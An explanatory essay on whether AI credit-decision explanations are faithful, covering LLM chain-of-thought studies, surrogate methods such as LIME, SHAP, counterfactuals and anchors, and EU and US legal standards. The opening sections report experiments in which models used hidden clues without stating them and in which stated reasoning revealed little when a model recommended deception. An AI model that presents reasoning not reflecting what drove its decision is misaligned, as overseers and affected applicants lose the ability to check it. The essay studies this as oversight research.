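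METR also had another language model judge whether each run used a clue, showing it the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with easy clues that the reasoning didn't mention, so reasoning can contain evidence of a shortcut without stating it.

METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues. This may also have made them more likely to disclose that they had done so, although the results held up under some attempts to make the models conceal their reasoning. The problems were also so hard that a correct answer without a proper derivation was suspicious in itself, which helped the detector. A bank's auditor would lack this advantage, because a refusal that cites Marta's debts looks normal whether or not her postcode caused it.

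### Does a loan decision need written steps?

METR's result covers tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. A model can check whether €20,000 is more than half of €30,000 without doing so. A typical loan decision requires weighing a modest number of facts and choosing between two outcomes, so it is more like judging a film review than solving a hard mathematics problem. On film reviews, most of the general-purpose models that Basu and Chakraborty tested gave the same answer whichever sentence of their reasoning was missing.

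A model might depend more on its stated reasoning when an applicant is borderline, such as someone with a high income and several missed payments. Basu and Chakraborty also wrote artificial reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. For three models that otherwise made little use of their reasoning, deleting a sentence of it changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single clear signal. Roughly two-thirds of the deletions still made no difference on the conflicting reviews.

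*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gives another reason for caution about judgements of this kind. The experiment gave the model Gemma 27B situations in which it could recommend honesty or deception, then removed the final decision from its reasoning. Another model tried to predict the decision from the remaining text. It was right about 97% of the time when Gemma recommended honesty, but only about 53% of the time, close to chance, when Gemma recommended deception. The reasoning therefore revealed little about the decisions an overseer would most want to catch, even though Gemma had been more than 90% confident in its recommendations and some of the texts ran to nearly 1,000 words.

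A bank could make the task harder, for instance by having the model calculate Marta's disposable income from two years of statements. The model would then probably have to write out real working, which an auditor could check. But the working would cover only the calculation. Even if the model calculated her disposable income correctly, her postcode could still change its decision, because the model can take a postcode into account without writing any steps. Similarly, a recruitment model could carefully add up a candidate's years of experience and still be influenced by her name. METR's finding supports trusting the text about the difficult parts of a decision, but discrimination is often one of the easy parts.

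### Stated reasoning as a legal explanation

The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and American lenders must accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. A bank that copies its model's reasoning into Marta's letter is claiming that it meets those standards. The experiments give no general basis for that claim, because models mentioned a known influence anywhere from almost never to about nine times in ten, depending on the model, the hint and the method of judging.

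In a paper first circulated in 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that stated reasoning alone isn't enough to explain a model. They say anyone who offers it as an explanation should test its faithfulness for the decision in question and report the results with it. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about stated reasoning, and found that 21.7% built a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text was faithful. That was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 in law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to conclude much about the field.

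They also answer the objection that this holds models to a stricter standard than people. In important settings, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but users often accept a model's reasoning unchecked. Training can teach a model to separate what it writes from what drives its answers, which doesn't normally happen to people. Researchers are also free to examine a network's internal calculations in ways that law and decency rule out for a loan officer's brain. The first point is the most useful for Marta, because the bank can fix the lack of checks.

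Asking a model to explain itself more thoroughly is unlikely to make its stated reasoning more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step of its reasoning was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but deleting a step still rarely changed the answer (15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% before).

The text still has legitimate uses. If it misstates Marta's debts, she has good reason to ask the bank to check its data. If it mentions her postcode, she has reason to investigate whether the postcode affected the result, though the mention doesn't prove that it did. If it leaves out her postcode, that is very weak evidence that the postcode played no part. The bank can also adopt the argument about her debts as its justification for the refusal, provided that a person has checked the figures and the policy,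 and that the bank doesn't present the argument in its letter as what drove the model.

To support a claim about what caused a recommendation, the bank would need evidence beyond the model's stated reasoning. It could adapt the hint test by rerunning past applications with only the postcode changed, then reading the reasoning wherever the recommendation switched. If that reasoning discussed only income and debts, the bank would know not to use it as an explanation.

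## How does a surrogate model explain a network?

Marta's bank can run its network on any application, including invented ones, and record the scores. It then fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to those scores. The method works on any kind of model because it needs only inputs and outputs, not the weights. The explanation is therefore inferred from the network's behaviour, and Mumuni and Mumuni caution that explanations made after training may not follow the true rationale of a prediction.

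### One tree for all customers

A global surrogate imitates the network for all applicants, while a local surrogate imitates it only for cases similar to one applicant's. To build a global surrogate, the bank could run 1,000 past applications through the network and train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's decisions. The bank wouldn't train the tree on who repaid their loans, because the tree should copy the network's mistakes too.

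The toy network from earlier approves anyone whose income exceeds twice their debts by at least €5,000. Each question in a typical decision tree is about a single figure, such as whether debts are above €15,000, so the tree can only approximate this rule in steps. Adding questions makes the tree match the network more closely but also makes it harder to read.

Researchers have extracted decision trees from neural networks since at least the 1990s. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, warn that these simple models can lead people to wrong conclusions, especially because it is unclear when they match the original.

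### Calculating fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's. For decisions, the bank can count the share of applications on which the two agree:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

Here f is the network, g is the surrogate, and the bracket equals 1 when they give the same decision and 0 otherwise. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 94%. The bank should measure fidelity on applications it did not use to train the tree. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) uses a version of this formula to measure how well an attacker could copy a lender's secret model.

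A surrogate may have high fidelity and still explain nothing. If the network approves 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90%.

For scores, researchers often use R², which corrects for this:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

The top sum measures the surrogate's errors, and the bottom one measures how much the network's scores vary around their average, f̄. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement. At 0, the surrogate does no better than predicting the average score every time, and a negative value means it does worse.

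### LIME: a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It relies on the idea that a network too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave almost like a simple linear model close to one case. To explain Marta's score, the bank would take four steps:

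1. Create several thousand variations of her application, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. Run each variation through the network and record the score.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles her real application.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few inputs.

The bank then reads the coefficients as it would those of any linear model, but only for applicants like Marta.

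Formally, LIME picks the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L is the sum of the squared errors over all the variations z, each weighted by π(z). D is the distance between a variation and the real application x, and the width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many inputs the linear model may use. For text and images, g uses a simplified description of the input, such as which words are present.

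A linear model has to give each input a fixed effect, so it misses interactions between inputs. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) give the example of a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. LIME gave the two most important patches of the image scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was already 77%, and adding the second raised it by only four percentage points. Sokol and Flach propose using a small tree as the local surrogate instead, because a tree can represent such interactions.

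### How close is close enough?

The bank also has to choose how much the variations may differ from the real application. Suppose it varies only Marta's income, in steps of €10,000, and weights all the variations equally. The toy network scores her 0.27 at every income up to €40,000, 0.73 at €50,000 and 0.95 at €60,000. The table shows the straight line that best fits these scores over each of three income ranges.

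| Incomes included | Change in score per extra €10,000 | R² | Income at which the line reaches the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 to €40,000 | 0 | Undefined, because the scores don't vary | Never |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | +0.09 | 0.50 | €45,000 |
| €0 to €60,000 | +0.11 | 0.64 | About €36,300 |

Marta actually needs an income of €45,000 to get the loan, which means a raise of €15,000. The narrowest range gives an explanation in which income has no effect. That is true of small changes to her income, but it doesn't help her get the loan. The middle range happens to give the right figure. The widest range has a higher R² than the middle one, but it would lead her to expect approval after a raise of about €6,300.

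In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell fitted lines over different ranges around the same point on a curve. Depending on the range, the score appeared to rise or fall as the input increased. They compare using such a line to pointing when a driver asks which way is north. This is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back.

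LIME can also give an empty explanation where the network's output does change with its inputs. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, trace this to the order of LIME's steps. LIME creates the variations without regard to the width, then uses the width to weight them. At a width of 0.75, the default for data in tables, a variation at a distance of 0.5 from the original application gets a weight of 0.64. At a width of 0.1, its weight is less than a ten-billionth, while the original still has a weight of 1. LIME is then effectively fitting a line to a single point, so it returns a constant and gives every input a coefficient of zero. This happened when Gaudel and colleagues explained a wine classifier at a width of 0.1. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 gave non-zero coefficients but changed the ranking of the inputs.

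Their alternative, S-LIME, creates variations at roughly the chosen distance and weights them equally. As that distance shrinks, its coefficients approach the network's true rate of change at that point. This doesn't help where the model is flat, as the toy network is around Marta. It also doesn't give the bank one setting for everyone. For three cases scored by the same deep network, the best widths differed by a factor of up to 200.

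### SHAP: dividing up a score

SHAP, introduced earlier, divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score by averaging each input's effect over every possible order of changes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted the formula from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among the players:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

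F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in score from adding i to S. To calculate v(S), the bank gives the inputs in S the applicant's values and all the others the reference values. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

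Suppose a refusal score is 1 if an applicant has both a short credit history and high debt, and 0 otherwise. To explain a score of 1, the bank starts from a reference applicant who has neither and changes one factor at a time. If history changes first, the score stays at 0 until debt changes and raises it to 1. If debt changes first, the change in history raises the score instead. Each factor raises the score by 1 in one of the two orders, so each has an average contribution of 0.5.

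Now the bank compares the applicant with someone who has a short history but low debt. Both have the same history, so changing it does nothing. Changing debt raises the score from 0 to 1 whichever feature is changed first, so debt gets all the responsibility.

| Reference applicant | Short history | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Has neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has a short history only | 0 | 1 |
| Has high debt only | 1 | 0 |

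Only the reference point differs between rows; the model and the refused applicant stay the same. In practice, developers usually average over a group of reference applicants. If 80% of the group had only a short history and 20% had neither factor, debt would get 0.9 and history 0.1. A lender could therefore change the reported reasons by choosing a different group, much as it can when it compares scorecard points for an American credit notice. Each row is a legitimate comparison, but the applicant can interpret it only if the lender discloses the reference point.

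Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the score has three desirable properties: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input's effect stays the same or grows. But they assume a method of filling in missing inputs, so their proof doesn't show which reference the bank should use.

Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation as a simpler model, so SHAP counts as a surrogate even though it produces a list of contributions. Its model starts with a base value and adds the contribution of each input that is present. One version, Kernel SHAP, calculates the contributions with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, but with different weights. The contributions add up to the applicant's score by design, so the match is no evidence that the explanation would hold for anyone else.

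### Counterfactuals and anchors

A counterfactual explanation of Marta's refusal might read: "You were refused because your income was €30,000. With an income of €45,000, you would have been approved."

To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and search for a changed application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target score y′, and the second penalises distance from the real application x. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. In the toy network, small changes leave Marta's score at 0.27, so a search starting from her own figures would have no gradient to follow. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result.

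What the bank tells Marta depends on how it measures distance. If it counts in euros, paying off €7,500 of debt is a smaller change than earning €15,000 more, so it would tell her to pay off debt. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically differ from the median by €12,000 and debts by €4,000, the income change counts as 1.25 and the debt change as 1.88, so the bank would tell her to earn more. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve something they can't change.

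A counterfactual search queries the network directly instead of fitting a model to imitate it, so counterfactuals are not strictly surrogates. A true counterfactual may still leave out an important cause. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. For the Black students in their examples, the counterfactuals that led to an average score included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. For the white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam result. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

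An anchor is a rule that almost always settles the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are. In the anchors paper, a model predicted which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. The anchor for one prediction was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, and the model almost always predicted a bad loan for borrowers with scores in that range.

To find an anchor, the software starts with an empty rule and adds conditions from the applicant's own data one at a time. It tests each candidate rule by generating cases that satisfy it and running them through the model. Precision is the share of those cases that get the same prediction as the applicant, and the minimum in the paper is 95%. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. The software selects the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough.

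Unlike a LIME explanation, an anchor makes clear which other applicants it applies to and which it doesn't. But borderline cases can need very long rules. For one man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his race, sex and country, so it did little more than describe him.

### How well surrogates match in practice

In an early test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to two kinds of readable model that classified product reviews, so they knew which words each model had used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This shows that LIME can identify the right inputs in simple models, but not that its coefficients are right or that it would do as well on a deep network.

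Gaudel and colleagues measured R² on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Even at the width that gave the best average result, LIME reached 0.72 on a diabetes dataset and only 0.31 on the Compas dataset. S-LIME reached 0.97 and 0.79. LIME also did poorly on a logistic regression, a readable model close to a linear one, identifying only 52% of the important inputs in the Compas data.

These figures apply near the case that LIME was explaining. People may apply an explanation more widely, especially since LIME doesn't indicate where it stops being valid. The anchors paper simulated a user who applied each explanation to new applicants regardless of how much they differed from the original one. For a neural network trained on loan data, this user predicted the network's output correctly 77.0% of the time with LIME and 96.7% of the time with anchors, but each anchor covered only 16.6%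 of applicants on average.

Zhong and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on three credit datasets. They treated LIME explanations as rules for identifying applicants whom the model would reject, then counted how often the rules flagged applicants the model would have accepted. The false positive rate was 19.78% on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loan applications from the website Kaggle. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had a rate of zero on all three.

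The model in this comparison was a readable set of rules, not a deep network, so the results don't show how LIME would perform on the network at Marta's bank. LIME also wasn't designed to produce rules for other applicants. But a customer who reads that her debts were too high will naturally assume that the same applies to others with similar debts, so the test is relevant to how people use these explanations. Zhong and colleagues left out SHAP because it reports which inputs mattered without giving a rule for combining them.

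### Right on average, wrong about Marta

Even a surrogate with high fidelity can give the wrong reason. Suppose a network refuses everyone in one new housing district and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 live in the district, and 90 of them have been at their address for less than two years, compared with 20 of the other 900.

The bank fits a tree to the network's decisions but leaves out postcodes, perhaps because including so many would make the tree hard to read. The tree refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Its decisions differ from the network's for 10 long-standing residents of the district and 20 recent movers elsewhere, so its fidelity is 97%.

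Marta moved into the district last year. The tree and the network both reject her application, so her case counts towards the 97% on which they agree. The bank uses the tree to explain the decision, and tells her she hasn't lived at her address long enough. If she waited two years and applied again, the network would still reject her. Her neighbour has lived in the district since before the new houses were built. The tree predicts approval for him but the network rejects him, so the bank has no reason to give him.

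A local surrogate that varied postcode and length of residence separately could find the real cause here, though it would not in every case. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that how much such methods reveal depends on how complex the model is allowed to be. A fidelity figure averages over many applications, so it can't show whether the surrogate has the right reason for the decision on Marta's. The bank could learn more by rerunning her application, as described earlier, changing only her length of residence and then only her postcode.

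## When does a surrogate's explanation mislead or say nothing?

The decision tree in the previous section gave Marta the wrong reason. A lender can also calculate an explanation correctly without giving the applicant any idea how its model would treat them next time.

Suppose two lenders judge applicants only on whether they have a short credit history and whether they have high debt. Each lender uses a model to calculate a refusal score and refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Model A gives a score of 1 to people with both flaws and 0 to everyone else. Model B adds 0.5 for each flaw.

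| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flaw | 0, approved | 0, approved |
| Short history only | 0, approved | 0.5, refused |
| High debt only | 0, approved | 0.5, refused |
| Both flaws | 1, refused | 1, refused |

An applicant with two flaws, a short history and high debt, asks two lenders for an explanation. Each lender calculates SHAP values by comparing them with an applicant who has neither flaw. The first lender uses Model A, the refusal score from the previous section's SHAP example, which gave each flaw 0.5 on this comparison. The second uses Model B, in which each flaw adds 0.5 regardless of which is added first. Both lenders therefore give the same explanation, 0.5 for short history and 0.5 for high debt. But if the applicant pays off the debt and applies again, the first lender will approve them and the second will refuse them. Neither lender has made a mistake,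 but the SHAP values don't show whether the flaws count separately or only in combination.

### Narrowing down the model

Günther and colleagues build a general test on this idea. A person who receives an explanation already has some idea which kinds of model the lender might be using. Once they know their own score, they can rule out every model that would have given them a different one. The explanation is informative only if it also narrows down how the model could treat other people.

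To state this precisely, let F be the class of models the recipient considers possible, f the lender's actual model, x₀ the recipient's application and E(f, x₀) the explanation. Two sets matter:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

F_predict contains the models that fit the recipient's score, and F_explain contains those that fit both the score and the explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other applicants. F_predict|S is the set of all the score lists that models in F_predict could give those applicants, and F_explain|S is the same for F_explain. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

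Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the left-hand set is strictly smaller, so there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that was possible before.

How much someone learns from an explanation depends on what they already know about the model. If the applicant with two flaws knows that a lender uses either Model A or Model B, SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.5 rule out neither. Suppose the applicant thinks the lender might also use Model C, which refuses everyone with high debt and ignores credit history. Model C would also give them a score of 1, but SHAP would attribute all of it to debt, so the same values now rule out Model C.

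The definition also covers explanations that are faithful but empty. A lender that tells an applicant "we refused you because of your score" is telling the truth but giving no new information. Less obviously, an explanation can rule out some models without revealing anything about other applicants. A decision tree's score stays constant between its cut-offs, so its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input, is zero for practically everyone. Marta can learn from a zero gradient only that no cut-off falls exactly on her figures. If a tree did have a cut-off there, moving it by a cent could leave the score of everyone in the sample unchanged.

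### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues apply the test to gradients, which LIME roughly estimates, and to SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on both its slope and how fast the slope changes |
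| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with a known maximum depth, or a function with a limited slope if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |

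The negative results rest on a similar construction. Given any model that fits Marta's score and any finite list of other applicants, one can alter the model to produce the required explanation for Marta without changing the others' scores. If the explanation is a gradient, the alteration can be confined to a tiny region around her application.

SHAP draws on more of the model, because its values depend on the average score and on the scores of all applications that share at least one exact figure with Marta's. But if incomes and debts can take any value, the chance that another applicant shares an exact figure with her is zero. A deep enough tree can score those matching applications differently from everyone else's.

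The result for SHAP holds even for additive models, in which inputs don't interact and SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. If the contribution of income can jump from one euro to the next, knowing what an income of €30,000 contributed doesn't help Marta predict what €30,001 would contribute.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness, because a changed application that would pass shows the model's decision for that application only, and a slightly different one might fail. If the bank could guarantee that it had found the nearest passing application, Marta would learn that every closer one fails, which is informative even for very complicated models. An anchor with 100% precision is also informative because it establishes the decision for a whole region of applications. In practice, counterfactual software searches by rules of thumb and doesn't guarantee that it has found the nearest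 passing application.

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided anchors don't overlap. A consumer group that pooled 1,000 refusal letters still couldn't be certain how the bank would treat the next applicant.

### What the proofs imply for deep networks

These are worst-case results. The unrestricted classes include models far more erratic than a bank would probably use, and an explanation counts as informative only if it rules out possibilities with certainty. A regulator who reads 1,000 letters citing debts as the reason may reasonably conclude that debts probably matter to the model. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work.

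The proofs also concern tabular data, such as the figures on a loan application, and don't settle whether the results hold for text and language models. They mostly assume that inputs vary continuously, but many fields on a real application are yes-or-no answers or rounded numbers. Applicants therefore often share exact values, and the argument about SHAP doesn't directly apply. SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, provided applicants are spread over the whole grid. Even for these models, it can fail when two inputs always move together, because it then relies on the model's scores for combinations that no applicant has.

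No theorem in the paper is specifically about deep networks. A real network has a fixed number of weights, so it can't vary without limit, and it may behave smoothly for most of a bank's customers. But Marta can't know whether it does, and the bank may never have measured it. So an explanation should come with a statement of how quickly the score can change.

The toy network shows how such a statement would help. Its score never changes by more than 0.05 for each €1,000 of income. Suppose the bank tells Marta this, and adds that she would have scored 0.73 with debts of €10,000. She can then work out that, with those debts, her income could fall by €4,600 and she would still reach the cut-off of 0.5. In fact, it could fall by €5,000. Without the limit, she would know the score for that one changed application but couldn't judge similar ones. Proving a tight limit for a large network is much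 harder, and she would learn little from a loose one.

Even an informative explanation may not be useful. It might rule out only models that nobody was worried about, or be too complicated for Marta to follow. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

### One decision, several explanations

Models A and B produced the same explanation despite behaving differently. Conversely, different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which, according to one method, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, while according to another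 it made refusal less likely.

The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that methods often disagree because they measure different quantities, and that every method depends on assumptions, such as what to compare the applicant with. Asking which method is right may therefore be a mistake. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods treat correlated inputs and interactions between inputs.

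Interactions between flaws can make SHAP differ from another reasonable measure of a flaw's importance, which is how far the score falls when the flaw is removed. In Model B, removing either flaw lowers the score by 0.5, which matches its SHAP value. In Model A, removing either lowers the score by 1, twice its SHAP value. Both figures for Model A are correct, but the applicant could learn only from the removal figure that fixing one flaw is enough.

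Some conflicts between explanations come from random sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP several times on the same models and predictions. SHAP software usually fills in missing inputs from a random sample of other people, here 100, so the results vary between runs. For one neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%.

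Explanations of the same type of network were much steadier on a smaller German credit dataset, where the usual top factor kept its place in about 96% of runs. Even there, two runs produced entirely different lists of the top three factors for one applicant whom the model confidently refused. An applicant who received only one of those lists would have had no reason to doubt it.

A lender could reduce this kind of variation by averaging many runs. Hwang and colleagues describe a setup, using samples of 100 people, in which explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender with a similar setup would probably have time to repeat the calculation for each refused customer, but would still have to choose a comparison group. A technique that summarises the group instead of sampling from it gave steadier results, but they often differed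 from those based on the full data.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used 24 datasets to compare SHAP values from models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' rankings of the factors had a correlation below 0.5. In an example from the paper, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor in the explanation is previous convictions for one model and age for the other.

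Conflicts were most common between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models can't. Both explanations may be faithful, because the models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But a bank's choice between two equally accurate models then determines which reasons its customers will receive.

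### When the explainer has something to lose

Conflicting explanations are a nuisance for a developer looking for a fault, but they are more worrying when the bank chooses which one to send to a customer who might sue. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the model to work well, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank that expects a customer to challenge its decision has little incentive to reveal anything that would support the challenge.

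The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues tested how much freedom this gives. Four methods produced markedly different attributions for one person in an income dataset. On German credit data, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. With so many counterfactuals available, a bank could easily choose one that doesn't mention postcodes.

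Explanations of a worthless model can also look plausible. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart. People can also deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation in terms of its inputs, so an outside examiner can't show that the bank chose the wrong one. An examiner could check whether the explanations are consistent with the model, but only with permission to run it. With that permission, they argue, the examiner would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for differences between groups.

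This is convincing advice for examiners but a weaker reason to give up on explanations for customers, because a rule could limit the bank's freedom without identifying a true reason. American regulators already do something similar for scorecards by naming two acceptable comparison groups. If a regulator prescribed one method, its settings and a comparison group, the explanation would be partly a matter of convention, but the bank couldn't tailor it to a troublesome case.

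Disclosure would help too, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. But neither measure would stop a bank from choosing a model partly for the explanations it produces. Bordt and colleagues found that two models that agreed on 94% of diabetes cases could produce different explanations even when their predictions matched.

### How the methods fare against legal standards

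Few researchers have asked lawyers whether these explanations would satisfy the law. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts to imagine advising a bank and to judge its explanations under the GDPR. The bank's model was a real set of decision trees trained on German credit data. The researchers collected nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

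Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations for an individual refusal. The three were a SHAP chart for that refusal, a pair of counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, and the output of the tool LORE, which gives the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
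|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one applicant | 8 | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Mixed views |

The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand and lacking information, and several wanted plain text instead of charts. One thought the counterfactuals "seemed great" for telling customers how to improve their creditworthiness, but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. It made little difference whether the model had been right to refuse the applicant. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

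Nine experts are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The study also tested the usefulness of the bank's explanations rather than their faithfulness, because the researchers assumed that they were truthful. That assumption may explain why the experts, contrary to Bordt and colleagues, mostly saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers. Another possible reason is that they answered the questionnaire as the bank's own advisers.

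Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, took a more numerical approach. They gave ten explanation methods scores from 1 to 5 for properties such as stability and brevity, then weighted each property by how strongly they thought the AI Act required it. For Article 86, the right of affected people to an explanation, they averaged three components:

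| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues ranked SHAP first and LIME last among the methods suited to Article 86. The rankings stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the underlying scores, which are the weaker part of the method. They drafted those scores with ChatGPT and revised every one after reading the literature. They describe the results as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

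SHAP's high marks deserve particular caution. Sovrano and colleagues give it full marks for faithfulness when the values are exact, and note that approximations can do worse. They also say its results are usually stable for a fixed model and input, which fits poorly with the changes Hwang and colleagues measured in the top-ranked factor. Even with exact values, the applicant with two flaws couldn't tell whether fixing one would be enough. A bank that chose SHAP because of this ranking could still leave its customers without the information they needed.

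*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) concerns a system under development for hospitals. The system predicts, among other things, how long patients will stay in intensive care, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when beds run out. A team of lawyers and engineers compared the AI Act's duties with what explanation methods could offer. They concluded that the methods can support transparency and human oversight, but that meeting all the duties also requires other measures, such as risk management and legal assessment.

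### Where a rough account is enough

The hospital's coordinators and the system's developers both want good predictions, so the setting is cooperative. Günther et al. and Bordt et al. accept that explanation methods are useful in such settings, especially for finding faults. If a developer at Marta's bank sees postcodes near the top of many attributions, she can change the postcodes and rerun the network. A false lead wastes some of her time, but the rerun will usually expose it.

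Developers can also learn from disagreements between methods. *XALIGN* (2026) compares three attribution methods on credit and weather data. When they agree, the explanation is less likely to be a quirk of one method, although agreement doesn't prove that the model has learned a correct or causal relationship. When they disagree, the cause may be an interaction between features, a sharp bend in the model's behaviour or a lack of data, so the analyst knows where to look more closely. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where interactions and correlations have less influence, and the methods give more consistent results within each region.

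Developers may also be able to build networks that are easier to explain. Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers which found that people could often interpret the gradients of networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs, while the gradients of ordinary networks were often noisy. A developer who limits how quickly a network's score can change can also report that limit alongside the explanation.

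Customers can sometimes use a rough account too. If an attribution lists debts among the main factors, Marta has reason to check the bank's figure for them, whatever the exact size of their contribution. But she needs something more reliable before she spends €7,500 on paying off debt. The applicant with two flaws was in the same position. Each lender could have helped by rerunning its model with the debt removed and reporting the result.

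## How can anyone test whether an explanation is faithful?

A lender can check a counterfactual by rerunning its model on the changed application. A claim about why the network refused Marta is harder to check. The bank uses a substitute explanation because it has no readable version of the true one, so it has nothing to compare the substitute with.

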